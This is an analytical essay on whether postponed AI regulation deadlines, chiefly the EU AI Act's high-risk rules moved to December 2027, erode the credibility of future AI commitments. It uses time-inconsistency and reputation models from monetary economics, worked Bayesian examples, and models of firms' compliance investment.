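# Do Postponed AI Safety Deadlines Undermine the Credibility of Future AI Commitments?

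## What a postponed deadline is and what credibility means

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest duties fall on high-risk AI systems, which are either used in listed sensitive fields, such as sorting CVs or assessing loan applications, or serve as safety parts of regulated products. The duties for the listed fields were due to begin in August 2026, and on 4 July 2025 a spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, ruled out any pause in the timetable. In November the Commission proposed a delay (Euronews, 2025), and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) moved their start date to 2 December 2027.

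Firms that spent 2025 preparing and firms that spent it waiting got the same sixteen extra months. The question is whether either group now believes the December 2027 deadline, and whether they will believe the next date or limit attached to an AI safety promise. A similar question applies to AI developers. Several have published frontier safety thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which they promise added safeguards or a halt, and some have since revised them.

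### Five changes that pass for a delay

People use "delay", "pause" and "grace period" loosely, for changes from which a firm ought to draw quite different conclusions.

- Lead time is the period between adopting a rule and applying it, fixed from the start. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with a date of 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems in the listed fields, so firms had two years and knew it.
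- Postponement moves an already announced application date to a later one, as when EU legislators replaced August 2026 with December 2027.
- A grace period is a time in which a rule applies but penalties do not. South Korea's AI law took effect on 22 January 2026, but according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, the ministry in charge is generally holding back investigations and fines for at least a year.
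- Dilution keeps a rule and asks less of the firm. The AI Act used to oblige firms to ensure that their staff were literate in AI; since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support that literacy, and need not guarantee any particular level of it.
- Repeal removes the rule. Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act weeks before its start date of 30 June 2026, so the original, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) pointed out, never takes effect.

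Real episodes can involve more than one kind of change on this list. Firms in Colorado faced a postponement, then a repeal, then a lighter rule. The state's 2024 law was due to start in February 2026, but legislators pushed the date back to June, according to Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm. They then repealed the law and replaced it with one that starts on 1 January 2027, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Until 2030, the attorney general must give a firm sixty days' notice and a chance to fix a violation, where possible, before taking action.

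The EU's 2026 regulation was also a mixture. Legislators postponed the high-risk dates and softened the literacy duty, but they also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans are evidence against reading the whole package as a retreat. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act overregulates, called the changes more cosmetic than real and complained that the EU had only given itself more time. If that is right, the high-risk rules are largely intact, apart from a carve-out for machinery, and the EU case is a fairly clean example of postponement. A second postponement is also easy to imagine, because most of what companies disliked about the rules in 2025 will still be there in 2027.

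EU legislators use "grace period" in a different sense from the ordinary one. In the European Union's 2026 regulation, it means an exemption for existing designs. If a maker has lawfully placed one unit of a type and model on the market before the high-risk rules start, it may sell further units without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. The AI Act also contains a grace period in the ordinary sense, for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other firms build into their own systems. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) has the duties for these models starting on 2 August 2025, but without fines for the companies that provide them. When the spokesman told reporters in July 2025 that there was "no grace period", he presumably meant no new one, since this one had been in the law from the beginning and was due to start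 four weeks later.

### What a firm believes

Credibility is the degree to which the people affected by a promise expect it to be kept. Most of the careful work on the idea concerns central banks. According to Drazen and Masson's *Credibility of Policies versus Credibility of Policymakers* (1994), the standard definition in that field is the expectation that a policymaker will carry out an announced policy. The economist Alan Blinder uses much the same definition in *Central Bank Credibility*, that people believe the bank will do what it says, but he found no general agreement on the term. Some theorists use it to mean a strong dislike of inflation, some that the bank gains by keeping its word, and others that something binds it to do so.

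The difference matters when a promiser misses a target. Blinder notes that Germany's Bundesbank missed 11 of 19 annual targets for money growth and still ranked among the most credible central banks in the world, because nobody doubted its determination to fight inflation. Similarly, firms could stop believing a regulator's dates but remain quite sure that it means to regulate. Or they might trust the new date but suspect that the rule will require little by the time it takes effect. The question of whether the EU has lost credibility is therefore too vague to answer unless it specifies what the EU is supposed to be credible about.

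For a firm deciding whether to spend money on compliance, the useful quantity is narrower. Expected enforcement is the probability the firm gives to a rule being applied on its stated date, combined with the penalty it expects. In the simplest version the two multiply:

expected enforcement = p × F

Here p is the probability that the rule applies on time, and F is the penalty the firm expects if it is not ready, allowing for the chance that nobody notices. For example, a hypothetical firm would pay €2 million to comply and expects a penalty of €5 million. At p = 0.9, its expected enforcement is €4.5 million, so compliance is worth it. At p = 0.3, it is €1.5 million, so compliance is not worth it, even though the fine in the statute is the same. Some definitions of credibility include the cost of complying. The development research service GSDRC cites work on climate policy in which a policy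 is credible if firms expect to gain more from complying than from deviating. It is clearer to keep the cost separate, because otherwise a rule would become less credible whenever compliance got more expensive, even if nobody doubted that it would apply on time.

Both quantities are beliefs held by the firm, and the text of the law is only one of the things that shape them. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), the spokesman Thomas Regnier said that these were legal deadlines adopted by the legislators and that the Commission could do very little about them. But he also mentioned a simplification package due later in the year. A journalist objected that the technical standards would not be ready until the following summer, and that the Commission's own executive vice-president had just told an interviewer that a decision on stopping the clock would come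 within a month. Regnier did not contradict her. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) reported pressure for a pause from companies and several member states. A compliance officer who followed all this could have read the law correctly and still put the odds that the August 2026 deadline would hold at sixty percent.

Tax research offers firmer evidence that beliefs about enforcement affect behavior. For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues sent small and medium-sized firms in Uruguay letters with true information about audit probabilities and penalty rates. They then surveyed the firms about their views of the auditing process and checked tax records to see what they paid. The letters changed how much firms paid, even though the law stayed the same. But the results fitted a model in which talk of audits frightens people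 and they largely ignore the probability, rather than the textbook model, in which a firm weighs the gain from evasion against the odds and cost of being caught.

Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024) ran a related experiment on payroll tax in Bulgaria. Announcing a high audit probability raised 50 percent more additional revenue than moral appeals did, and a variant with a vague probability suggested that neglect of the odds played only a minor part. The two experiments differ on whether firms weigh the odds, which matters for deadlines. If firms do, the multiplication above is a decent guide, and a delay that cuts p from 0.9 to 0.6 should affect their spending. If they act out of fear instead, the same cut might have no effect, or a large one if it makes the regulator look weak. Neither experiment involved moving a date, so they are evidence about how firms respond to expected enforcement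 but not about how a postponement changes that expectation.

### Having more time and having doubts

Suppose a firm needs ten months to get a high-risk system ready. Under the old deadline it would have started in October 2025, but under the new deadline of December 2027 it can wait until February 2027. Its managers may be certain that the rules will apply on the new date. This is the timing effect, the fall in present preparation that comes only from having more time. A second firm has stopped work because its managers expect another postponement. This is the credibility effect, the fall in preparation that comes from doubting the new date or the rule itself. An inspector who visited both firms in the autumn of 2026 would find nobody preparing at either, and could not tell from that alone which effect was responsible.

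A little notation shows what it would take to tell them apart. Write P(T, E) for how much a firm prepares when it has time T left and expected enforcement E, with 0 for before the delay and 1 for after. Then

P(T₁, E₁) − P(T₀, E₀) = [P(T₁, E₀) − P(T₀, E₀)] + [P(T₁, E₁) − P(T₁, E₀)]

The first bracket is the timing effect and the second is the credibility effect. P(T₁, E₀) is hard to measure because it is the preparation of a firm that has the longer period but unchanged confidence, and no firm under the postponed rule is certain to be in that state. The nearest substitute is a similar firm under a similar rule whose date was always that far off. If firms with sixteen months left prepare less when the date has moved than when it never did, that is evidence of lost credibility, but a drop in activity after the announcement alone is not. The other option is to wait until February 2027, when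 the two firms in the example start to behave differently because the one that believes the date begins preparing.

Firms may also work slowly for other innocent reasons. Harmonised standards are technical specifications, and a firm that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's researchers record that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one standard for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026. A firm may be waiting for the rest to avoid doing the work twice. Another firm may do almost nothing because it plans to put one unit on the market before December 2027 and sell the same design under the exemption afterwards. That plan makes sense only if the firm expects the rules to start on time, even though it looks like contempt for the deadline.

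The law firm Cooley told its clients not to "stand down on compliance planning" and described the extra months as more time to prepare. It did not question the new date in that advice. But law firms earn money from compliance work, and the advice shows only how clients could have interpreted the delay, not how they did.

### The claim in three links

The worry that postponement undermines AI commitments is really a chain of claims, and it can break at any of these points:

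1. Does a delay lower the expected enforcement of the same rule?
2. Does lower expected enforcement lead firms to prepare less?
3. Does a delay lower belief in other promises, by the same body or by others?

Whether a delay lowers expected enforcement depends on what people believe, and Blinder warns that credibility is hard to measure. He suggests that when a central bank has a public target, the gap between that target and what markets expect can serve as an objective measure. Bond markets offer no such measure for the start of the high-risk rules, so direct evidence has to come from surveys and testimony, ideally from the same firms before and after the delay. Theory and the record of earlier postponed rules can help show what a sensible firm should conclude. One relevant theory is time inconsistency, in which a plan is best when announced but no longer best for its maker once others have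 acted on it. In Colorado, anyone who discounted the June 2026 date after the first delay turned out to be right, though that is one case.

The reason for a delay should also matter. Drazen and Masson argue that whether a policymaker keeps a promise depends on circumstances as well as character, so even a tough policymaker may break one in bad times. EU legislators blamed circumstances, saying that standards and national authorities were late. A firm that accepts this explanation learns little about the legislators' resolve, but it does learn that the date depends on the standards bodies and that it should watch them.

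The easiest step to test is whether expecting enforcement leads firms to prepare, because researchers can tell firms different things and compare how they respond, as the tax experiments did. Statistical studies of firms facing reversed or uncertain rules can add evidence about larger investments. On those, GSDRC's summary of climate policy includes only the claim that low credibility "may" delay compliance.

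Spillover to other promises is the hardest of the three to establish. It requires a second promise that the delay did not change, and evidence of what people thought of that promise before and after the delay. Case histories and the later record of the same promisers are about the best evidence available. A paper from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, treats credibility as a flow that changes with each observed miss and reputation as a stock that builds up over time. It cites Benjamin Franklin's view that one bad deed can destroy a good reputation, but the Bundesbank's 11 misses suggest that a reputation can be more durable than that.

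Expert conviction is a poor guide to how much credibility matters. In Blinder's survey, the heads of 84 central banks rated the importance of credibility 4.83 out of 5 on average. Yet the studies he reviewed, which used a bank's independence as a stand-in for its credibility, found no sign that more credible banks could bring inflation down at lower cost, and two found the opposite.

Credibility also depends on who made the promise. The Commission said there would be no pause, but Parliament and the member states' governments had to vote for the new date, so a disappointed firm could lose trust in any of the three. A developer that promises to observe a safety threshold often also decides whether to keep that promise, and it may face no fine for breaking it. Someone who watched the EU move its date might conclude that governments give way when industry pushes hard enough. That would be a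 reason to doubt that a government would step in if an AI developer ignored its own threshold, but it wouldn't alone be a reason to expect the developer to do so.

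## Theory: how a delay changes what firms expect

A government may postpone its own deadline even without industry lobbying. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a government that wants only what its citizens want, and knows exactly what its policies will do, can make a plan that it later prefers to abandon. This problem, called time inconsistency, gives firms a reason to doubt a deadline before anyone has postponed it.

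### The plan and the day

The argument needs only two periods. In the first, people make a decision x, such as where to build a house. In the second, the government chooses a policy π. People choose x with an eye to the policy they expect, and S(x, π) measures how well society does in the end. (The original also has a policy in the first period and private decisions in the second, which do not change the point.)

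A government that fixes π in advance should count two effects: what the policy does when it arrives, and what the expectation of it does to people's earlier decisions. Its best choice satisfies

∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x)(∂x/∂π) = 0

By the second period, people have already chosen x. A government that decides then has no reason to count the second effect, so it solves

∂S/∂π = 0

The two choices coincide only if expectations about the policy do not affect x, or if x makes no difference to society. Otherwise the government will want to depart from its plan. People can work this out, so they ignore the announced plan and expect the government to do whatever it prefers when the time comes. They are right, and everyone does worse than under a plan that nobody could change.

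Kydland and Prescott gave the example of a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built, but where dams and levees are worth their cost once houses are standing. If people were sure that the government would never build flood defenses, they would live elsewhere. Because they know it will protect them, they build houses there, and the army engineers then build the levees. Patents are the other example. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but if the government made that decision afresh for each invention, there would soon be few new ones. Patent law prevents this by fixing the inventor's rights beforehand.

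In these examples, the problem is that nothing makes a later policymaker consider how a choice affects decisions that people made earlier, in anticipation of it. Once the houses are built, the government is right to build the levees. Kydland and Prescott rejected the idea that policymakers fail because they are "stupid or evil", or because they ignore the future.

A compliance date works much like the flood plain example. Firms choose whether to prepare, and the government chooses whether to apply the rule on the date or postpone it. Suppose there are 1,000 firms with one product each. If 900 are ready, applying the rule takes 100 products off the market, which the government can probably accept. If only 200 are ready, it removes 800, perhaps including software that hospitals rely on, and a well-meaning government may prefer to wait. One unprepared firm cannot cause a postponement, but a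 firm that expects most of the others to be unprepared has good reason to expect one.

The same rule can therefore end in two ways. If firms expect the date to hold, they prepare, which makes it easy to keep, but if they expect it to slip, they don't prepare, and it slips. Doubt can discourage preparation well before a formal delay, which makes the European Commission's mixed messages in July 2025 look harmful. Regulators can take some comfort that the temptation to postpone a deadline shrinks as more firms get ready, since each one makes the date easier to keep. With patents, the temptation to break the promise grows as more people rely on it, because there are more inventions to copy.

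The theory of time inconsistency applies to a plan that would have worked if people had believed it, and it assumes that nothing unexpected happens between the two periods. If the EU postponed its deadline only because standards and authorities were late, August 2026 had become a bad date for reasons unrelated to what firms expected. Moving it would then be a correction rather than a case of time inconsistency. But the two kinds of postponement look the same to firms from outside.

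### Two years' notice

Kydland and Prescott ended by proposing that governments follow rules simple enough that any departure is obvious, and make those rules slow to change except in emergencies. The US Congress, for example, could pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after a two-year delay. They thought this would rule out almost all discretionary policy, because a legislature cannot exploit current conditions with a law that starts in two years.

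Fixed lead time is a commitment device, an arrangement that makes it hard or impossible to go back on a promise. The AI Act's two years of lead time were nominally one, but they covered only the original rule, not amendments to it. The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties was already in force in July 2026, weeks before those duties were due to start. If amendments had also needed two years' notice, a postponement adopted in the summer of 2026 would have taken effect in the summer of 2028, and the duties would have started on schedule. A last-minute postponement is nearly the opposite of fixed lead time, because the legislature decides after seeing which firms have prepared.

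Sweden had something similar to the proposed lag before 1914. According to Bordo and Kydland's *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1992), its parliament could change the laws on gold only by taking the same decision twice, with an election in between. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) points out that rules under such arrangements would have to be quite simple, which would make it hard to respond to unforeseen events. For example, under a strict two-year lag, the high-risk rules would have applied in August 2026 even if the standards were unfinished.

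### Reputation in place of a binding rule

Most governments are free to change their laws, yet they keep many of their promises. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) offers an explanation, which is that people stop believing a government that breaks its word. Its example is a central bank that promises low inflation. The bank can gain by creating more inflation than people expect, because surprise inflation temporarily lowers unemployment and reduces the real value of the government's debts. If the bank does this, people expect high inflation in the next period, and the bank then has no better option than to deliver it.

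The gain from cheating is the temptation, and the discounted cost of the lost trust is the enforcement. For a promise of zero inflation,

temptation = b²/2a

enforcement = q × b²/2a

where b is the benefit of surprise inflation, a the cost of inflation itself, and q the weight that the bank puts on the next period compared with this one. A promise holds only if the enforcement is at least as large as the temptation. Since q is below 1, a promise of zero inflation fails. The lowest rate that the bank can credibly promise is

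(b/a) × (1 − q)/(1 + q)

The term b/a is the inflation rate that results when nobody believes any promise. Suppose it is 10 percent. A patient bank with q = 0.9 can then promise inflation as low as about 0.5 percent and keep its word, while an impatient one with q = 0.5 can go no lower than 3.3 percent.

Applied to regulation, this implies that legislators who care mostly about the next few months can credibly promise only a mild rule. If they announce a strict one, firms will discount it. Diluting a rule might therefore make it more credible. For example, firms may find it easier to believe that regulators will enforce the EU's softened literacy duty than the original one.

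Barro and Gordon assumed that people distrust a government for a single period after it breaks a promise, but they acknowledged that they had no satisfactory way to choose that length over any other. It cannot be zero, because reputation would not restrain a government that could restore it instantly. In their basic model, permanent distrust deters best and does no harm, since a government facing it never cheats. In a version where people sometimes mistake bad luck for cheating, permanent distrust becomes harmful and a shorter period is likely to be better. These results do not show how many years of disbelief a regulator should expect after moving a date.

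In another group of models, reputation is the public's belief about what kind of government is in office. Backus and Driffill (1985), in *Inflation and Reputation*, borrowed this approach from the game theorists Kreps and Wilson, who studied players unsure of what their opponent wants. Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, assumed that the public cannot tell whether a policymaker has bound itself to zero inflation. People start with some probability that it has and use Bayes' rule to update that probability on new evidence. An uncommitted policymaker has a reason to imitate a committed one for a time, because this keeps expected inflation low. Eventually it lets inflation rise, and doing so once destroys its reputation completely.

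In Barro's model, promises kept early on are weaker evidence of commitment than they look, because even an uncommitted government has a reason to keep them. Doubts about a government that is committed also hurt the economy in the model, because inflation turns out lower than people expected. Similarly, if firms half expected a reprieve from a deadline, fewer of them would be ready when the regulator enforced it on the announced date.

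### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and come from no survey. Suppose firms think there are two possible kinds of government. A firm one keeps an announced date with probability 0.8 and a soft one keeps it with probability 0.2. At the start, firms give a probability of 0.7 to the government being firm and 0.3 to its being soft. With the penalty set at 1, so that expected enforcement is just the probability that the rule applies on time,

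expected enforcement = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

Now the government postpones. A firm government would have done this with probability 0.2 and a soft one with probability 0.8, so by Bayes' rule the new belief that it is firm is

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

Expected enforcement of the new date falls to about 0.42. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

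| What firms have seen | Belief that the government is firm | Expected enforcement of the next date |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| One delay | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Two delays | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| One delay, then one kept date | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| One delay that either kind of government would have made | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The hypothetical firm from earlier would pay €2 million to comply, or €5 million in penalties if it didn't comply and the rule was enforced. Its expected penalty starts at €3.1 million, drops to €2.1 million after one delay and reaches €1.4 million after two. Compliance is barely worthwhile after the first delay, and after the second it costs more than the expected penalty.

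Trust recovers fully after one kept date only because of the numbers chosen. A soft government is four times as likely as a firm one to delay, and a firm government is four times as likely as a soft one to keep a date, so one kept date exactly offsets one delay. Suppose a firm government keeps 95 percent of its dates and a soft one keeps half. A single delay then lowers the believed probability that the government is firm from 0.7 to 0.19, and it takes four kept dates in a row to bring it back above 0.7. Trust is slow to rebuild when both kinds of government keep most of their dates, because a kept date is then weak evidence of which kind is in office.

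The last row of the table matters most for the EU. If the technical standards did not exist, and no government would have applied the rules without them, firms learn nothing from the delay about how firm the government is. They also expect the same enforcement as before, provided they think the standards will be ready next time. Real firms will be less sure. Suppose they thought there was an even chance that missing standards would force any government to delay, and that otherwise the original probabilities applied. A delay would then lower their belief that the government is firm from 0.7 to about 0.61, and expected enforcement from 0.62 to about 0.57, which is a small but real loss. Firms could therefore accept the same arithmetic and still disagree about how much credibility the EU lost, because they disagree about whether the missing standards were the true reason for the delay.

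The decline in the table is gradual, unlike the sudden collapse in Barro's model, because here even a firm government sometimes delays. *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information*, which extends this work, also makes the evidence less clear, because random shocks stop the public from seeing exactly what the government did. Its results on low inflation still broadly support those of Backus and Driffill and of Barro. In the later model in *Credible Reforms* (2016), the policymaker's reputation suffers temporary losses but builds up over time, and the public almost surely ends up convinced. This is encouraging for a regulator that has delayed before, though the model assumes that the policymaker follows the best strategy for winning the public over.

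All these calculations depend on the government remaining the same kind. If an election replaces it, firms should partly return to their starting beliefs. This doesn't apply to the December 2027 date, because the European Parliament that voted for the delay will still be sitting then.

### What outsiders can see

People can punish a broken promise only if they notice it. In *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, Stokey (2003) applied this to a central bank that can promise either a fixed exchange rate or a certain growth of the money supply. Everyone can see the exchange rate, so a breach shows at once, and in her model the threat of lost trust is enough to prevent one. The public cannot directly see how fast the bank means money to grow, so it has to judge from inflation, which also moves for reasons outside the bank's control. The bank therefore sometimes loses the public's trust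 even though it kept its promise. Stokey concluded that the visible promise can be better even if it controls inflation less accurately.

Anyone can see whether a legislature has kept a start date, but the date is only loosely connected to whether AI systems are safe, which is what people ultimately care about. A legislature could keep the date and still remove the rule's substance. Weakening a rule is also harder to notice than postponing it. Most people would need a lawyer to explain what changed in the AI Act's literacy duty, for example. If legislators know this, those who want to retreat quietly have a reason to weaken a rule rather than postpone it.

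Frontier safety thresholds are closer to the money-supply case. When a developer runs its own tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, outsiders have to infer from incidents and published reports whether the developer kept its promise. The theory predicts that some breaches will go unnoticed and that some developers will lose trust after an accident even though they kept their promises.

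Stokey also models a government that chance makes either farsighted or myopic in each period. Households can invest their goods or hide them. A myopic government raids invested capital whenever it needs money, so a farsighted one has to treat investors especially well to keep them investing. Society can instead adopt a simple cap on the capital tax. The cap reduces a farsighted government's useful flexibility, but it prevents a myopic one from doing the worst damage. In her numerical example, the cap is the better choice once the chance of a myopic government passes 40 percent. The cap does only modest harm even when the government is certain to be farsighted, whereas the outcome in which nobody invests is too bad to fit on her charts.

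The 40 percent depends on the numbers she chose and is not evidence about AI law, though her general argument still applies. Writing a date into a statute keeps a short-sighted minister from moving it by decree, but offers little protection against a short-sighted legislature.

Her model also assumes that chance picks the government afresh each period, which conflicts with the worked example. Under this assumption, past behavior does not help firms predict what the next government will be like. If politics really worked this way, firms would learn nothing about the next date from one delay, and it would be sensible for them to always discount every government's announced dates by the same moderate amount.

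### When flexibility pays

So far the best promise has been the one that is hardest to escape. That can't be right in general, because things do go wrong that nobody planned for. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, compared the average losses to society under different approaches to monetary policy when the economy suffers random shocks. Let k be the strength of the distortion that tempts the central bank to create surprise inflation, and V the variance of the shocks. In the simplest case, with the model's weights set to one and a bank that controls inflation exactly, the losses are:

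- full discretion: 2k² + V/2
- a rigid rule: k² + V
- a rule that specifies the right response to every shock: k² + V/2

A rigid rule beats discretion as long as V is less than 2k², that is, when shocks are small relative to the policymaker's temptation to cheat. Larger shocks favor discretion. The case for full discretion is stronger for AI than for, say, seat belts, because legislators know much less about what the technology will look like by the time a rule applies.

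A rule that covered every shock would be better than either a simple rule or full discretion, but it is hardly practical. Some shocks are too rare for anyone to know the right response in advance, and Flood and Isard argued that the public would struggle to check whether a central bank was following a complicated formula that it kept revising. They proposed combining a simple rule that anyone can verify with discretion for unusual events. Their 1989 follow-up, *Simple Rules, Discretion and Monetary Policy*, found that such mixtures can do better than both full discretion and rigid adherence to the rule. An escape clause is a condition, stated in advance, under which a promise may be suspended. The economist Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model added a fixed cost that a government must incur to override its central bank, so an override is worth threatening only after a large shock.

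An escape clause can also backfire. If firms expect the government to use it, they prepare less, and their lack of preparation creates the emergency that justifies using it. This is the same problem as in the flood plain example, except that here the statute provides for the relief in advance.

The gold standard is the best-known historical example of a rule with an exception. A government on gold fixed the price of its currency in gold and exchanged one for the other on demand. Bordo and Kydland argued that the leading countries treated this as a rule they could suspend in wartime, on the understanding that they would return to the old price afterwards. In their formal version, the suspension lasts for the war plus a fixed period of adjustment, the same in every war. Wartime lenders to the government know these terms and price them in. A government that decides to extend the suspension beyond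 the adjustment period breaches the rule, whatever reason it gives.

Britain's record was messier than the formal version. It suspended payments in gold in February 1797, under threat of a French invasion, and people expected the suspension to last for months. After the wars ended in 1815, the authorities set the return to gold for 1816 and later for 1818, but each time the Bank of England asked for a postponement because exchange rates were unfavorable. Bordo and Kydland count these post-war delays as breaches and say that each gave the public a "negative signal" about whether the government would ever resume. An act of 1819 then set a timetable that ended in May 1823, and Britain was back on gold in 1821, two years early. So a government can keep a promise even after repeated postponements have each weakened public belief in it.

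Bond yields give a rough measure of whether investors believed one US government deadline. The government issued paper money, called greenbacks, during the Civil War, and in 1875 Congress set 1 January 1879 as the date when it would become convertible into gold. The economist Charles Calomiris used bond yields to estimate how much investors expected the greenback to rise, and compared this with how its value later changed. According to Bordo and Kydland, investors' errors were close to zero in most half-years. One exception was the first half of 1876, which they attribute to an election that threatened the plan. Investors seem to have doubted the date briefly and then believed it again, and the government met it.

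These are favorable cases, though. Bordo and Kydland's 1990 version of *The Gold Standard as a Rule* cautions that other countries often treated the gold standard more as a desirable goal than as a rule. Britain had also maintained convertibility for most of a century before it suspended payments in 1797, whereas the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties before they had ever applied to anyone.

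### What makes a delay an exception

Together with the updating example, these theories suggest four conditions under which a firm should treat a delay as an exception to a promise and not as a breach of it:

- The promiser named the condition for a delay before it arose.
- Firms can check for themselves that the condition has arisen.
- The promiser did not bring the condition about, and a firm government would have delayed as readily as a soft one.
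- The delay has a fixed end, after which the original rule applies.

Strictly speaking, Bayes' rule requires only the third condition. If both kinds of government would have delayed, the delay carries no information about which one is in office. The other conditions help firms judge whether the third holds now and whether it will hold next time. Advance notice matters because something relevant will be late over two years, so a government that may choose its reason afterwards can nearly always find one.

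Bordo and Kydland discuss a similar problem with technical changes to the gold standard. If most people accept that new information prompted a change, they should behave roughly as if the new terms had applied from the start. Of the two effects of a delay described earlier, only the timing effect then remains. The more people suspect that the new information is an excuse, the more their behavior will differ.

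The EU's postponement meets some of the conditions. Anyone could see that the standards were late, and the postponing regulation set a fixed new date and left the duties mostly intact. But the AI Act of 2024 had no clause that suspended the high-risk date if standards were missing. It is also debatable whether the EU itself caused the standards to be late. Standards bodies write them, but the Commission requests them, and EU legislators chose a date that depended on unfinished work. A firm could reasonably conclude that the first delay was mostly an exception. A second delay on the same grounds would be harder to see that way, since legislators set the December 2027 date knowing that standards can be late.

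### From one rule to another

The worry about AI commitments in general needs one more assumption, that beliefs about one rule carry over to others. The reputation models described here cannot test it, because each of them follows a single promise. A small extension of the worked example shows what is at stake. Suppose a government has made promises A and B, and firms think there is a probability c that the same disposition, firm or soft, governs both. Otherwise the two are unrelated. After one delay to A, expected enforcement of B is

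c × 0.42 + (1 − c) × 0.62

If c is 1, B loses as much credibility as A did. If c is 0, B loses none, and if c is 0.5, B's credibility falls to 0.52. The size of B's loss depends on c, and theory does not provide a value for it.

There is a little historical support for the idea that credibility carries over from one commitment to another. Bordo and Kydland argued that when a country honored its gold commitment towards other countries, its commitment at home became more credible. They also thought that Britain's return to gold in 1821 may have helped it borrow more heavily in the First World War, nearly a century later. But both cases involve the same promise, or nearly the same, made to different people or at a different time, rather than a separate promise about something else. Stokey describes reputations area by area. She says that countries with stable governments often behave well where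 it matters most, such as in honoring their debts, protecting patents and keeping monetary policy fairly steady. She adds that theorists understand little about how governments build such reputations.

A plausible guess is that c is high when the same people are responsible for both promises under the same pressures, and low otherwise. A second postponement of the high-risk rules would involve the same institutions, the same industry and perhaps the same late standards. An AI developer's safety threshold is a promise made by a different party, so a firm would need some reason to think the developer and the EU share a weakness before trusting the developer less because the EU had moved a date.

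Carry-over would also mean that meeting one deadline raises belief in the others, just as a delay lowers it. The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began on time in August 2025, despite pressure for a pause. With the probabilities in the worked example and c equal to 1, meeting that date would exactly offset the effect of the later delay to the high-risk rules. Anyone who thinks the delay damaged belief in the rest of the AI Act therefore has to count the August 2025 date as well.

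## Theory: when firms prepare and when they wait

Doubts about a deadline do little harm if firms prepare for it anyway. A firm with doubts still has to compare the cost of preparing with the risk of being unprepared if the deadline holds, and some firms will keep preparing after a delay that makes others stop.

Let c be the cost of preparing early, and s the part of that spending that is useful even if the rule never arrives. Let L be the cost of being unready when the regulator enforces the rule. L is wider than the penalty F used earlier, because it also includes doing the missing work in a hurry and any sales lost in the meantime. If p is the probability that the rule applies on time, the expected costs are

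- preparing early: c − s
- doing nothing: p × (L − s)

The second line subtracts s because a firm that is caught unready ends up doing the useful work too. Preparing is the cheaper choice if

p > (c − s)/(L − s)

A firm with c = 1, L = 2 and s = 0 has a cut-off of 0.5. In the worked example of how beliefs change, one delay lowered p from 0.62 to 0.42, so this firm prepares before the delay and stops after it. If s is 0.4 instead, the cut-off is 0.375 and the firm keeps preparing. After one delay, the firm keeps preparing only if s is at least about 0.28, meaning that 28 percent of its spending would be useful without the rule. After two delays, when p has fallen to 0.28, that share must be at least about 61 percent.

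But a fall in p from 0.9 to 0.7 would not stop either firm. So if most firms started well above their cut-offs, a survey could find that confidence in a deadline has dropped sharply while preparation has hardly changed.

### What is useful anyway

It takes judgment to sort AI compliance work into high and low s, but some cases seem fairly clear. An inventory of the AI systems a firm uses has a high s, because the firm needs one anyway to manage security, contracts and data protection. Logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, also has a high s, because engineers use it to trace faults and answer complaints. Conformity paperwork has a low s. If the high-risk rules never apply, a firm has little use for a technical file in the AI Act's format or a signed declaration that its product conforms. Bias testing is in between, because a lender exposed to discrimination claims would want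 some of it regardless, though perhaps not in the exact form the EU requires.

A firm that starts to doubt that a deadline will hold should therefore drop the paperwork first and keep the logs. The measured effect of a delay would depend on whether researchers counted finished conformity files or inventories.

Some compliance work also outlasts the rule that prompted it. Glazer and Lave (1994), in *How Regulations Can Succeed Where Taxes Do Not*, argued that carmakers who had retooled their assembly lines for fuel-efficient cars would not reverse the change even if a later government repealed the rules. Their figures fit this argument. The average for American-made cars rose from 26.3 miles per gallon in 1985 to 27.4 in 1988, even though gasoline had become cheaper and the US government had relaxed its fuel economy standard from 27.5 in 1985 to 26 for the next three model years. But a carmaker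 may keep an efficient assembly line only because it has already paid for it. The s in the formula is what the work would be worth to a firm that has not yet spent the money, which may be much less.

### Waiting for news

The formula gives the firm only two options, but the firm can often also wait until it is clearer whether the rule is coming. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the standard account of why waiting can be worthwhile.

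Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building the factory now has an expected profit of $300, so the usual textbook rule is to build. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, its expected profit is $386 in today's money. The extra $86 is the option value of waiting, and it comes entirely from avoiding a factory that the firm would regret. With these prices, the firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642.

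According to Glazer and Lave, waiting has this value only when the firm can't get its money back, will learn more as time passes, and can still invest later. Under these conditions, the margin a firm should demand can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel found that under quite reasonable assumptions it may be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

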